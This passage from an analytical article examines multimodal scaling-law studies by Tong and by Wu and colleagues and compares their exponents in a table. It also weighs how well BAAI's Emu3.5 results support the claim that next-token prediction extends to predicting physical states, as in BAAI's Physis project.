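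The study did not include a model like Emu3, so it doesn't show which method is better for the same amount of computation. Its biggest comparisons used about 10²¹ operations, around a hundredth of the rough estimate for Emu3's training on images. Its default design uses SigLIP 2 to read pictures. When the team trained models on raw pixels instead, they came fairly close to the default at answering questions but drew noticeably worse pictures.

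### What the scaling studies measure

Huang told his interviewer that scaling laws extend from language to the physical world. A scaling law is a formula for how a model improves as its developers add parameters, data and computing power. Researchers usually train many models of different sizes and look for the best model size *N* and amount of data *D* at each computing budget *C*:

$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{a}, \qquad D_{\text{best}} \propto C^{b}, \qquad a + b = 1$$

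Tong and colleagues found that the exponent *a* was 0.47 for language and 0.37 for vision, so scaling up vision takes more additional data and less additional model size than scaling up language. Compared with a model of 1 billion parameters, one of 100 billion would need 14 times as much visual data relative to text, and one of a trillion would need 51 times as much. A mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, halved the difference between the two exponents.

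Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, got quite different numbers. The team, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent, trained mixture-of-experts models on up to 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal ones. With a hundred times as much computing power, the two studies would recommend the following:

| Study and type of data | Model size grows by | Data grows by |
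|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, language | 9 times | 11 times |
| Tong and colleagues, vision | 5 times | 18 times |
| Wu and colleagues, language | 20 times | 5 times |
| Wu and colleagues, multimodal | 18 times | 6 times |

The figures for Tong's group are for models without experts, and the last row is for the mixture with the most multimodal data. Differences in design explain some of the disagreement, but the studies also measured different things. Tong's group measured how well a model removes noise from pictures, whereas Wu's group tested how well its models understand them. Learning to draw may require more examples than learning to understand pictures. Either way, the exponents shouldn't be assumed to hold for other models or measures.

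Wu and colleagues also estimated how multimodal training affects language ability. When they added multimodal tokens equal to 10 per cent of the text, a model needed 4.7 per cent more computing power in total to match a text-only model on text. At 30 per cent, it needed 16.9 per cent more. Both increases were smaller than the computing power needed to process the extra tokens. Matching the text-only model may also require a different balance between model size and data, so adding the tokens alone doesn't guarantee it. Still, the modest increases are encouraging for BAAI's original decision to train on all modalities from the start.

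However, neither study used discrete picture tokens. The evidence in *Emu3.5* comes mainly from one model, whose errors on nine test sets kept falling as training went on. That is encouraging, but establishing a scaling law requires comparing several models. The results are weak evidence about whether token-based models will keep pace with diffusion models at larger sizes.

*Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) comes closer, since it examines models that predict picture tokens. No tokenizer was best at everything, and the ranking changed between predicting text and predicting pictures. The error on plain text depended largely on the language model the researchers started with. Much of Emu3.5's language ability may therefore come from Qwen3, so a larger model trained from scratch would be a better test of Huang's claim.

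### From the next token to the next physical state

Most models of 2025 and 2026 put text and pictures through one transformer, and nearly all use next-token prediction for text. They differ mainly in how they handle pictures. *From Models to Systems*, a survey from September 2026, still lists a unified way of representing different kinds of data as an open problem and notes that the units need not be discrete. OpenAI described the image generator it added to GPT-4o in March 2025 as autoregressive, a return to that approach after years of using diffusion. But OpenAI didn't publish the design, so the model's results don't show whether discrete tokens are enough.

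Developers now know several ways to build a good multimodal model, but they haven't agreed on which is best, and BAAI itself changed much of its method between 2024 and 2025. Wang Zhongyuan's statement in June 2026 that the technical approach to these models was more or less worked out therefore seems premature.

By then BAAI had moved on to Physis and the goal of predicting a scene's next physical state. The Emu3.5 paper's abstract had already used similar language, describing a model that "natively predicts the next state across vision and language", although that model was still trained to predict the next token.

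The change is substantive because a token and a physical state are different things. Emu3.5's video data contains about one still frame every four seconds, so a glass can fall off a table and break between two frames. A model trained on such frames may learn that broken glass tends to follow a fall without learning how fast the glass fell, how heavy it was or what would have happened on a carpet. BAAI did test whether Emu3.5's robot scenes obeyed physical laws, but it had ChatGPT judge the pictures, without measuring anything.

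Huang identified the same gap in the interview. He said a robot that runs into a wall needs to know whether the wall is concrete, wood or glass, and current training data mostly lacks information about such properties. He proposed adding scientific and molecular data and continuing to scale. That fits his belief that next-token prediction works for everything, but he was also conceding that internet video isn't enough.

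Physis won't necessarily confirm or refute that belief, because "next physical state" describes what a model should predict, and a developer could represent that state with tokens, continuous numbers or both. A useful test would be to change one thing in a scene, such as the weight of a box or the slope of a floor, and compare the prediction with what happens. Researchers would learn much more about Huang's claim by running this test on a token model and a diffusion model of equal cost than from another comparison of image quality.
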